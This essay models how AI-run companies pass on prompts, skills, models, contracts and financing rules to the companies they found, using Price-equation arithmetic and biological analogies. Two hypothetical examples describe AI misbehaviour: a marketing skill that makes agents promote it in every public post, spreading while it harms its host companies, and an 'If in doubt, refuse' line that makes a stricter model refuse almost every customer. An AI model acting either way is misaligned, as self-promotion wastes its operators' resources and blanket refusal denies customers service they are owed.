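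Some of Birch's contracts do not come from Alder. If both companies accept a payment service's published terms, their obligations match because the service offers everyone the same contract, just as a rented model writes apologetic letters for all its customers. If Alder negotiated an agreement that also covers companies under common ownership, Birch may benefit from the original promise, but a single breach or cancellation would affect both companies.

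Contract wording is therefore a replicator if a person or program uses it as the pattern for the next contract. Edits persist into later copies, as the merger trees show. Its fidelity ranges from about 0.5 for heavily negotiated documents to nearly 1 for fixed forms. At an r of 0.5, a particular wording would have to double the number of copies its users leave just to keep its share, while at 0.7 it would need an advantage of 43%. A clause's function may survive rewording, so these figures probably overstate the advantage that the rules in contracts need. The obligations fail the first test, and they are often what makes a routine profitable. Birch can inherit Alder's replacement rule exactly and still lose money on it until it finds a supplier willing to bear the cost.

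### Money moves, but financing terms can be copied

A government bond is both a contract and part of a country's capital structure, so the bond studies are relevant to finance. Mexico's voting terms spread to many other borrowers, and more than half of new bonds under New York law came to share them, but Mexico's money did not spread with the terms.

Suppose Alder has $100,000 in cash and puts $40,000 into Birch. Alder now has $60,000 and shares in Birch, and the total cash is unchanged. If Alder split the same $40,000 between two companies, each would get half as much, whereas ten companies can all receive the full text of Alder's prompt. The money also brings nothing specific to Alder, because $40,000 from a bank would buy the same stock of hinges. It is a resource whose amount matters a great deal to a young company, but it contains no instructions for how Birch's agents should treat a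 customer.

Money can still produce a resemblance that looks like inheritance. If sources with $100,000 and $200,000 each put 40% of their cash into a new company, the new companies start with $40,000 and $80,000. An observer who calculated the slope of the new companies' cash against their sources' original cash would report a heritability of 0.4, although nobody had copied anything. To distinguish copying from transfer, the observer would have to check whether the sources still had the money they put in.

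Financing terms carry information, such as who has how many votes, how much each department may spend, when the company must stop spending, and how much profit it pays out to its owners. Birch's founder can copy many of these rules without asking anyone by reusing Alder's charter before outside investors arrive. Paperclip's company packages already include budgets and approval rules. Other terms need another party's consent. If Alder's lender requires it to keep its margins above 15%, Birch can copy that requirement into a draft loan agreement, but it binds Birch only once a lender signs. The founder could instead instruct Birch's pricing agent to stop free replacements when margins fall below 15%, but no lender would enforce that rule.

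### Replicator dynamics without a replicator

Economists who follow Nelson and Winter have a standard way to model the link between profit and growth, called replicator dynamics. The British economist Stanley Metcalfe did much to develop it for competition between firms. In a simple version, a firm's share of the market changes each year according to

sᵢ(next) = sᵢ + a × sᵢ × (πᵢ − π̄)

Here sᵢ is the share of firm i, πᵢ is its rate of profit, and π̄ is the average rate weighted by share. The constant a sets how fast extra profit turns into growth. A firm that is more profitable than average gains share because it can invest more or charge less. The equation multiplies by sᵢ because a larger firm with the same advantage gains more share in absolute terms.

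With a set at 1, Alder and two invented rivals would develop as follows.

| Firm | Share this year | Rate of profit | Share next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30% | 20% | 32.4% |
| Rival A | 50% | 10% | 49.0% |
| Rival B | 20% | 5% | 18.6% |

The average rate of profit rises from 12% to 12.31%. The rise of 0.0031 equals the variance of the firms' profit rates, so the average rises faster when those rates differ more. In the Price equation, this rise is the selection term, and the transmission term is zero because the model holds each firm's profit rate constant.

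"Replicator" here means anything that grows in proportion to its present size and its relative success. The equation does not require anything to be copied. If Rival A gained share because it owned a cheap warehouse next to a motorway, the equation would describe its growth equally well. The shares also do not show whether one firm founded another. The model does assume that a growing firm keeps its rate of profit, which in practice may require accurate copying inside the firm. If Alder's second warehouse works less well than its first, Alder's profit rate falls as it expands and the forecast is wrong.

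Financing terms enter the model through the variable *a*. A firm that earns 20% on its capital and pays out three quarters of that can grow by only 5% a year from its own funds, while a firm that earns 10% and keeps it all can grow by 10%. A payout rule can therefore let the less profitable firm gain market share.

### Lasting is different from being inherited

The best argument for treating contracts and capital structure as the replicator is that they can outlast everything else in the company. Within ten years, Alder's owner might replace the model eight times, rewrite the prompts, delete the old memories and rebuild the refund program, yet Alder's charter, its main shareholder and a twenty-year loan could all still be in place. Contracts and capital structure also determine who may change the other components, so they would influence all of them. If anything gives Alder a continuous identity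 through those years, it is probably the charter and the claims of its owners and lenders.

This shows persistence but not replication. Alder still has the same charter after ten years, and nobody has copied it, so there is no r to measure. The charter also does not automatically survive the company. If Alder goes bankrupt and closes, its charter lapses and its lenders divide what is left. Long-lived companies could come to outnumber the rest, like Yudkowsky's long-lived stars, without passing on what made them last.

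A shared owner can make the distinction hard to see. If the same person controls Alder and Birch, she may impose the same cautious spending on both for as long as she controls them. The clearest test is whether Birch still limits its spending in Alder's way after it is sold to an unrelated owner. If it does, it has probably inherited a rule, and if the habit ends with the sale, it came from the previous owner.

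Persistence does help a rule that people also copy. A company that survives for twenty years can be the source of more new companies than one that lasts for two, so a prudent payout rule could spread because the companies that have it live longer. Some financing terms could also protect other components. Suppose that Alder's charter requires a shareholder vote before anyone changes the customer agent's instructions, and that this cuts the share of instructions changed at each copying from 10% to 1%. Half of the instructions would then remain unchanged after about 69 copyings instead of 7, provided that each new company also received the charter rule.

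Money, shares and loans are therefore not replicators, but voting, budget and payout rules can be if the founder copies them as text and the new company applies them. These rules pass the tests of copying and persistence as easily as a prompt does, and the payout example shows how they could affect growth. There is no evidence that they do so from one AI-run company to the next. The closest studies, on bonds, follow countries that borrowed repeatedly rather than companies that founded others.

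## When the components have different lineages

The founder of a new company can copy only the payout rule from Alder and get the prompts, skills, software and contracts elsewhere. An AI-run company may therefore have a separate line of descent for each component. This limits selection among companies, which builds only on the components that stay linked to the companies that did well.

### One company, several family trees

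Suppose a third owner sets up Cedar Parts, which sells spare parts for power tools. He copies Birch's instructions because he likes how Birch treats its customers. He gets the refund program from Alder, a parcel skill from a public library, and his model from a developer that neither Alder nor Birch uses.

| Component | Source of Alder's version | Source of Birch's version | Source of Cedar's version |
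|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A ready-made company template | Alder | Birch |
| Skill for damaged parcels | A public library, version 3 | The same library, version 3, through a link in Alder's package | The same library, version 5 |
| Refund program | A freelance programmer | Alder | Alder |
| Model weights | An AI developer | The same developer | A different developer |
| Supply agreement | A law firm's form | Alder | A newer form from the same law firm |
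| Memory | Alder's own trading | Birch's own trading and 400 of Alder's records | Cedar's own trading |

Cedar's instructions descend from Birch's, and its refund program descends from Alder's. Its weights don't come from any spare-parts company. The w in the Price equation, the number of new companies set up from a source, therefore differs by component. Alder has directly supplied its refund program to two new companies, but its instructions to only one.

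Paperclip's package format can preserve some of this history. A company file can include a whole team from another author's repository by linking to a fixed version, and a program that builds packages may add a lock file with the fingerprint of every linked item. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all had lock files, an observer could see which outside skills they share, but a matching fingerprint would not show whether Birch got a skill through Alder or took it directly from the library.

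Biologists have a similar problem with the microbes that live in and on animals. An animal's genes come from its parents, but its microbes may come from a parent, from other animals or from its surroundings. Biologists call a host and its microbes together a holobiont. Week, Ralph and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative genetics of microbiome-mediated traits*, sort the microbes by whether their ancestry follows the host's:

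- Lineal microbes have stayed with one line of hosts over many generations. Alder's instructions are lineal as long as each new company copies them from its source.
- Non-lineal microbes have lived in the same population of hosts but have moved between lines. A skill that one AI-run company publishes and an unrelated one installs is like this.
- Novel microbes come from outside, and their ancestors never lived in the hosts' ancestors. Rented weights are like this, because only the developer ever held their predecessors.

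### The Price equation with two components

An invented population of 100 companies shows how much these distinctions matter. Half have better instructions (p = 1) and half have worse ones (p = 0). Half rent a better model (m = 1) and half a worse one (m = 0), with 25 companies in each of the four combinations. The trait z = p + m could stand for the quality of customer service. Each company is the source of w = 1 + 0.5z new companies on average, and the new companies then replace the old ones.

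| Instructions (p) | Model (m) | Companies | Trait (z) | New companies from each (w) | New companies in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 1.5 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 50 |

The average trait z̄ is 1 and the average w̄ is 1.5. Since z is the sum of two components, each term of the Price equation splits in two:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, p) + Cov(w, m)] / w̄ + [E(w × Δp) + E(w × Δm)] / w̄

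Cov(w, p) is the average, over the four groups, of each group's difference from the average w times its difference from the average p. In the order of the table, the products are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, so the covariance is 0.125. Cov(w, m) is the same by symmetry. Selection therefore contributes (0.125 + 0.125) / 1.5, or 0.167. This figure does not depend on how the new companies get their components, because it concerns only the success of the old companies.

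If new companies inherit both components, Δp and Δm are zero and the average trait rises to 1.167. Counting directly gives the same average, 0.583 + 0.583, because 87.5 of the 150 new companies have the better instructions and 87.5 have the better model.

Now suppose that new companies inherit their instructions but get either model at random, with equal chances. The new companies of a source with m = 1 have an average m of 0.5, so Δm is −0.5, and for a source with m = 0 it is +0.5. Sources with the better model have 1.75 new companies each on average, and the others have 1.25. Therefore

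E(w × Δm) = ½ × 1.75 × (−0.5) + ½ × 1.25 × 0.5 = −0.125

Dividing by 1.5 gives −0.083. This cancels exactly what selection achieved through the model, and the average rises only to 1.083.

Suppose the developer moves every new company to the worse model. Δm is −1 for sources that had the better model and 0 for the rest, so E(w × Δm) is ½ × 1.75 × (−1) = −0.875. Dividing by 1.5 gives −0.583.

| How new companies get their model | Selection | Transmission | New average trait |
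|---|---|---|---|
| From their source | +0.167 | 0 | 1.167 |
| At random | +0.167 | −0.083 | 1.083 |
| The developer moves everyone to m = 0 | +0.167 | −0.583 | 0.583 |

In the last case, the average falls by more than 40%, even though companies with a high z produced twice as many new companies as those with z = 0.

### Adaptation builds up in what travels with the company

If the random case continues, the odds that a company has the better instructions grow by a factor of 1.4 each generation (1.75 / 1.25). After ten generations, 97% of companies have them, while the better model is still in half of the companies, as at the start. If someone then improves the better instructions, the improvement builds on a version that nearly every company has, whereas selection among these companies never spreads the better model that widely.

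Selection can still work on a component that doesn't come from the source company. Suppose that each new company can copy its choice of model from any company in the old population, and that an old company's chance of being copied is proportional to the number of new companies it produces. The share of new companies with the better model is then 58.3%, and the average trait is again 1.167, as if every new company had copied its own source. If all old companies are equally likely to be copied, the average trait is 1.083.

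Week and colleagues draw this distinction for microbes. In their analysis, novel microbes cannot contribute to a response to selection on hosts, and lineal ones contribute most reliably. Non-lineal microbes can contribute if only surviving hosts supply them to the next generation. They contribute little if hosts shed them into the surroundings before selection, because hosts that later fail then supply the next generation too. By the same logic, a skill library contributes little to the response to selection if companies publish their skills in their first week, before anyone knows how well the companies do. It would contribute more if it removed the skills of companies that later failed.

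Whether selection can act on a holobiont at all is a disputed question in biology, and the disagreement is mostly about this point. Roughgarden (2020), in *Holobiont Evolution*, built two versions of a model. In one, offspring get their microbes from their parent, apart from a little mixing. A share μ of each host's microbes enters a common pool, and every host gets an equal part back, so a host with n microbes ends up with

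n(next) = (1 − μ) × n + μ × n̄

where n̄ is the average. With μ = 0.1 and an average of 6, a host with 2 microbes moves to 2.4 and one with 10 moves to 9.6. The microbes then multiply, and hosts reproduce according to how many they carry. Mixing slows selection because it makes hosts more alike. With complete mixing, all hosts would be identical and selection would have nothing to work on.

In the other version, all parents release their microbes into one pool, and each young host draws a random sample from it. Selection still worked because hosts with many helpful microbes did well and released more of them, so the next generation started with more. Random sampling kept hosts different from one another. Roughgarden calls this collective inheritance and suggests it might also describe culture, in which the young learn from the pooled knowledge of the previous generation. Harmful microbes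 declined in both versions, unless they multiplied so quickly within hosts that selection among hosts could not offset their growth.

van Vliet and Doebeli (2019), in *The role of multilevel selection in host microbiome evolution*, reached a more restrictive conclusion. They asked when selection on hosts can favour a trait that helps the host but costs the microbes something. In their model, the resemblance between the microbes of parent and offspring fades with time. Selection on the pair works only if this fading is slow, which requires more transmission from parents than from elsewhere. Hosts must also reproduce quickly relative to the evolution of their microbes.

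Roughgarden replied that their model is comparable only to her version with inheritance from parents, and that she had not set out to study trade-offs between microbe and host. That seems to explain most of the disagreement. A shared pool can spread components that do well when their hosts do well. A component that helps its host but spreads less as a result probably needs to come mainly from the source company.

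The requirement for quick reproduction also applies to companies. If Alder's agents replace 2% of the company's own skills every week with versions from public libraries, a company copied from Alder after three months gets 77% of the original skills (0.98^13), and one copied after a year gets 35% (0.98^52). Unless the library versions reflect which companies succeeded, a company copied after a long wait inherits little of what selection favoured.

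Faithful inheritance is not always best for the new company. In *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations buffer the loss of host fitness*, Pearman, Rodrigo and Santure (2025) simulated 100 hosts and 200 types of microbe in changing surroundings. When offspring got most of their microbes from their parent, the microbes did better and the hosts did worse. The conflict was smallest when microbes went through many generations in each host's lifetime. Cedar's owner may also do better with the best model now on sale than with the one that suited Alder two years ago, although switching models interrupts the line of descent.

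### Components that spread at their hosts' expense

A component with its own route into new companies can become common even while it harms the companies that have it. Burt and Trivers (2008), in *Genes in conflict*, collect cases of genes that spread while harming the organisms that carry them, in species from yeast to humans. One of the clearest cases comes from flowering plants, most of which produce both pollen and seeds. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a few genes of their own. In most flowering plants, these genes pass to offspring only through seeds, while the genes in the cell nucleus pass through both.

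Plants usually inherit mitochondria only through seeds, so a mitochondrial mutation that stops a plant from making pollen does not reduce its own transmission. If the plant uses the saved resources to make 10% more seeds, the mutation leaves 10% more copies. Nuclear genes are also passed on through pollen. If plants fertilize one another, the average plant passes on as many nuclear genes through pollen as through its own seeds, so a plant without pollen would have to make twice as many seeds to pass on as many nuclear genes. If the gain in seeds is between 0 and 100%, selection favours the mitochondrial mutation but opposes a nuclear mutation with the same effect.

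Such mutations cause a condition called cytoplasmic male sterility in many wild and cultivated species. Populations of bladder campion, a common wildflower, consist of female plants and plants that make both pollen and seeds. If mitochondria passed only through pollen, the same reasoning would favour mutations that cut seed production instead. *Paternal Inheritance of Mitochondrial DNA May Lead to Dioecy in Conifers* considers this possibility for conifers, some of which have sterile male or female parts, though at the time nobody had studied whether mitochondria play a role.

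A skill in a public library can also spread without a company being copied. Suppose that a skill for writing marketing emails tells agents to recommend it in every public post. Writing the posts takes up the agents' time, so companies with the skill are the source of 10% fewer new companies. Copies inherit the skill, and in each generation 20% of the new companies that did not inherit it install it after reading a recommendation. Starting from no companies, the skill reaches 82% of them after ten generations and eventually reaches all of them. Every company is then 10% less successful as a source of new companies than before.

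If companies with the skill produce a fraction c fewer new companies, and a fraction h of the companies without it install it each generation, the skill settles at h/c of the population, or at all of it if h is at least c. In this example c is 10%, so with a 5% installation rate the skill would settle at half the population. Without any installations, its share would fall by up to 10% a generation. The selection term in the Price equation is negative throughout, but the transmission term outweighs it until the skill's share settles.

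The rule also shows why copying a company whole gives some protection. Ågren and Clark (2018), in *Selfish genetic elements*, explain that genes of this kind need sex between unrelated organisms to spread. Without sex, such a gene stays in one line, which then loses out to lines that don't carry it. Likewise, if owners always copied one company whole and installed nothing else, a harmful skill could not outlast the companies that carried it.

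Some components do harm only where it does not affect their spread. Since men do not pass on their mitochondria, a mitochondrial mutation that harms only men can become common. Ågren and Clark describe a mutation that causes an eye disease mainly in men. A woman who came to Quebec in the 17th century carried it, and it has since spread among many of her descendants. Similarly, if a skill library ranks skills by ratings from their first week, damage that appears after six months does not lower a skill's ranking. A contract clause that does damage only in a default can also spread as the law firm using it takes on more work.

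### Components that fit only each other

Many plants have evolved nuclear genes, called restorers, that counteract the male-sterility mutation. Once females are common, pollen is scarce, so any nuclear gene that restores pollen production leaves many copies. According to *The evolutionary dynamics of cytoplasmic male sterility* (Frank, 1989), wild populations tend to keep several kinds of sterilizing cytoplasm (the part of the cell outside the nucleus, which holds the mitochondria), and only some restorers work against each kind.

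If the mutation and its restorer both reach every plant in a population, all the plants produce pollen and seeds as before, and neither gene has a visible effect. *A Cryptic Cytoplasmic Male Sterility Unveils a Possible Gynodioecious Past for Arabidopsis* describes such a hidden system in thale cress. The conflict shows up only in crosses with a population that lacks the restorer, when some of the offspring inherit the mutation without the restorer and cannot make pollen.

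*Silene, a versatile model system*, a review of the bladder campion and its relatives, notes that females can persist in a population only if restorer genes reduce the fitness of the plants that carry them. Otherwise, the restorers spread to every plant and the females disappear.

Company files can contain hidden corrections of this kind. Suppose Alder's model is too generous with customers, and its owner has added the sentence "If in doubt, refuse" to the instructions. Together, the model and the instructions produce a sensible refund rate. Cedar gets the instructions through Birch and runs them on a stricter model, so it refuses almost everybody. The sentence does Alder no harm, so Alder's owner has no reason to remove it or even remember it. Someone who copied Alder's model and wrote new instructions would give too much away.

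A change to the invented population shows how such a match affects selection. Again, 25 companies have each combination of p and m, but now a company gives rise to two new companies if p equals m and one if not. If new companies copy both components together, the share of matched companies rises from 50% to 67% in one generation and to 97% in five. If they get their models at random, the share is 50% in every generation, because each founding breaks up the matches that selection favoured.

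Companies with p = 1 and companies with p = 0 both produce 1.5 new companies on average, so Cov(w, p) is zero, and so is Cov(w, m). An observer who counted only instructions would therefore miss their effect, which is large but depends on the model they are paired with.

It is uncertain how common such tight matches are. Most transfers of the chess prompts to another model raised the score, which suggests that many instructions are not tied to one model. In *DarwinX*, Zhang and colleagues, who evolved Salesforce's agent, go further and claim that what evolves is general competence that survives a change of model. An evolved harness scored 84.7% on Terminal-Bench with a stronger model, compared with 83.2% on the original one. Because the new model was stronger, this comparison does not show how much of the harness's gain survived the change.

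Cedar's owner could borrow a precaution from DarwinX's rule for merged versions and test the assembled company on Birch's and Alder's old customer letters before opening for business.

### A single supplier can change every company at once

In the invented population, selection raised the average by 0.167 in a generation, and the developer's decision then lowered it by 0.583, the share of new companies that would otherwise have had the better model. If the decision had affected only half of those companies, the loss would have been half as large. How much a supplier can change the population's average therefore depends on its share of the customers and on how much the change affects each one.

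The loss may also last. If all companies stay on the worse model, the instructions keep improving, but the average trait cannot exceed 1, its starting value. After five more generations it would be about 0.91.

A supplier can also improve every company at once. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky imagines a gene that saves its whole species from extinction. The gene doesn't become more common, because organisms without it benefit equally. Likewise, a better model that reaches every company gives none of them an advantage over the others.

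Whether a company can refuse a change depends on how it holds the component. Alder, Birch and Cedar can each decide when to update a skill, and they can keep an old supply agreement until it expires, but they cannot keep a rented model after its developer retires it. Companies that run their own copy of an open-weights model can keep it, though they are then using an ageing model.

Different lineages also matter to anyone who wants to change how AI-run companies behave. A regulator that persuaded three model developers to make their models refuse a fraudulent billing practice could affect most companies within weeks. Correcting the same practice in prompts would require reaching every owner, and any uncorrected prompt would pass the practice on to later companies. But a developer's change can also introduce a mistake into every company that uses its model on the same day.

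### One replicator, the whole package, many, or none

There are four ways to answer what replicates when components have separate histories. Each fits a different situation, so they conflict less than they seem to.

One component is the replicator for a particular trait if it accounts for nearly all of the inherited differences in that trait. Among companies that rent the same model and use the same software, for example, differences in refund policy may come almost entirely from the instructions. But no one component is the replicator for companies in general, because a company's refund limit may be in the program, the tone of its letters in the model, and its knowledge of left-handed hinges in the records.

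Another answer is that the whole package is the replicator, as Dawkins allowed for the genome of an asexual organism. Similarly, some claim that a host and its microbes, together called a holobiont, evolve as a unit. Hurst (2017), in *Extended genomes*, argues that this view is useful where microbes pass directly from parent to offspring. Without such transmission, the success of the microbes becomes less closely linked to that of the host. *A pluralistic view of holobionts in the context of process ontology* concludes that most holobionts do not meet the heredity requirement for evolving as a unit.

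Roughgarden's description of the dispute suggests a practical test. In selection on holobionts, one calculation predicts the number of each host-and-microbe combination from the numbers in the previous generation. In ordinary coevolution, two calculations track host genes and microbe genes separately, although each depends on the other. For companies, the package is the right unit if an observer needs to count combinations, as in the example where p had to match m, and if new companies usually receive the combination intact.

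The second condition is hard to meet. If each of six components has an independent 90% chance of coming from the main source, all six come from it in 53% of foundings (0.9^6). After five successive foundings, only 4% of companies would still have an unbroken package. The answer therefore fits owners who restore or duplicate complete packages, such as someone who opens ten identical shops in ten countries. It fits poorly where people assemble companies from libraries.

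If components come from different sources and their effects are roughly additive, it is better to treat each component as a replicator. Biologists do this when they follow genes instead of organisms. It is also the only one of the four approaches that predicts that the marketing skill becomes common while its hosts do worse. Roughgarden quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha on a related choice between counting kinds of collective and counting kinds of particle within collectives. An investor asking which companies will multiply should count companies, while a security researcher asking how far a flawed skill will spread should count copies of the skill.

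Companies set up from Paperclip's packages probably fit this third answer best. In the package format, instructions, skills and model names are separate items with separate sources, and owners can select, skip or replace each one.

The remaining answer is that there is no replicator, only heritability. Week and colleagues refine that measure by using "heritability" for the part of the variation due to the host's genes and "transmissibility" for the part due to microbes that pass between generations. In the invented population, half the variation in z comes from instructions and half from models. If new companies inherit both, heritability and transmissibility are each 0.5. If they inherit instructions but get their models at random, heritability is still 0.5 and transmissibility is 0.

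These figures can be used to predict a response to selection without a list of replicators, as long as conditions stay the same, but they don't show a change that affects everyone. The slope between source and new companies is 0.5 both when models are random and when the developer moves everyone to the worse model, yet the average trait is 1.083 in the first case and 0.583 in the second. A researcher with only the slope would have to learn about the developer's decision separately.

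This answer suits traits that depend on many small causes, such as a company's general tone, and populations without good records. It also fits if evolution among companies hardly matters, as Yudkowsky argued. The record of AI-run companies so far is consistent with his view.

### How to state a finding

"Prompts are the genes of AI-run companies" is too vague to test. A claim that someone could check would look like this, with invented figures:

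Among 60 spare-parts companies set up from Paperclip packages in 2027 and 2028, all renting the same model, new companies inherited differences in refund rates from their source companies mainly through the customer agent's instructions. Swapping the instructions between companies moved 8 of every 10 points of the difference in refund rates. About 90% of the instructions carried over from one founding to the next.

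The finding names the trait, the population, the time span and the component, and leaving out any of them could make it wrong.

The trait here is the refund rate, and a result for it doesn't show what determines other traits. In the same companies, speed of reply might depend on the software, and completion rate on the match between instructions and model.

All 60 companies in the population rent the same model, so the finding doesn't measure the model's influence. Among companies that rent models from five developers, the instructions might account for only half of the differences. The population is also defined by how people set up the companies, because owners who copy whole packages will pass on different things from owners who pick parts from libraries.

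A line might go through one or two foundings in the two-year time span. At 90% survival per founding, 81% of the original instructions remain after two foundings and 35% after ten, so a finding about two does not support a claim about ten. The researcher should also end the period or start a new one when the developer retires the model, because averaging over the change would mix the effects of inheritance and the new model.

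The component is the customer agent's instructions, a narrower description than "the prompt" or "the harness". A researcher who finds that only the sentence with the 30-dollar limit matters should name that sentence. If the effect appears only with a particular model, the component is the text and the model together. The researcher should also say how the component reached each company, because the files could be identical whether the companies copied the sentence from one another or each took it from the same public template.
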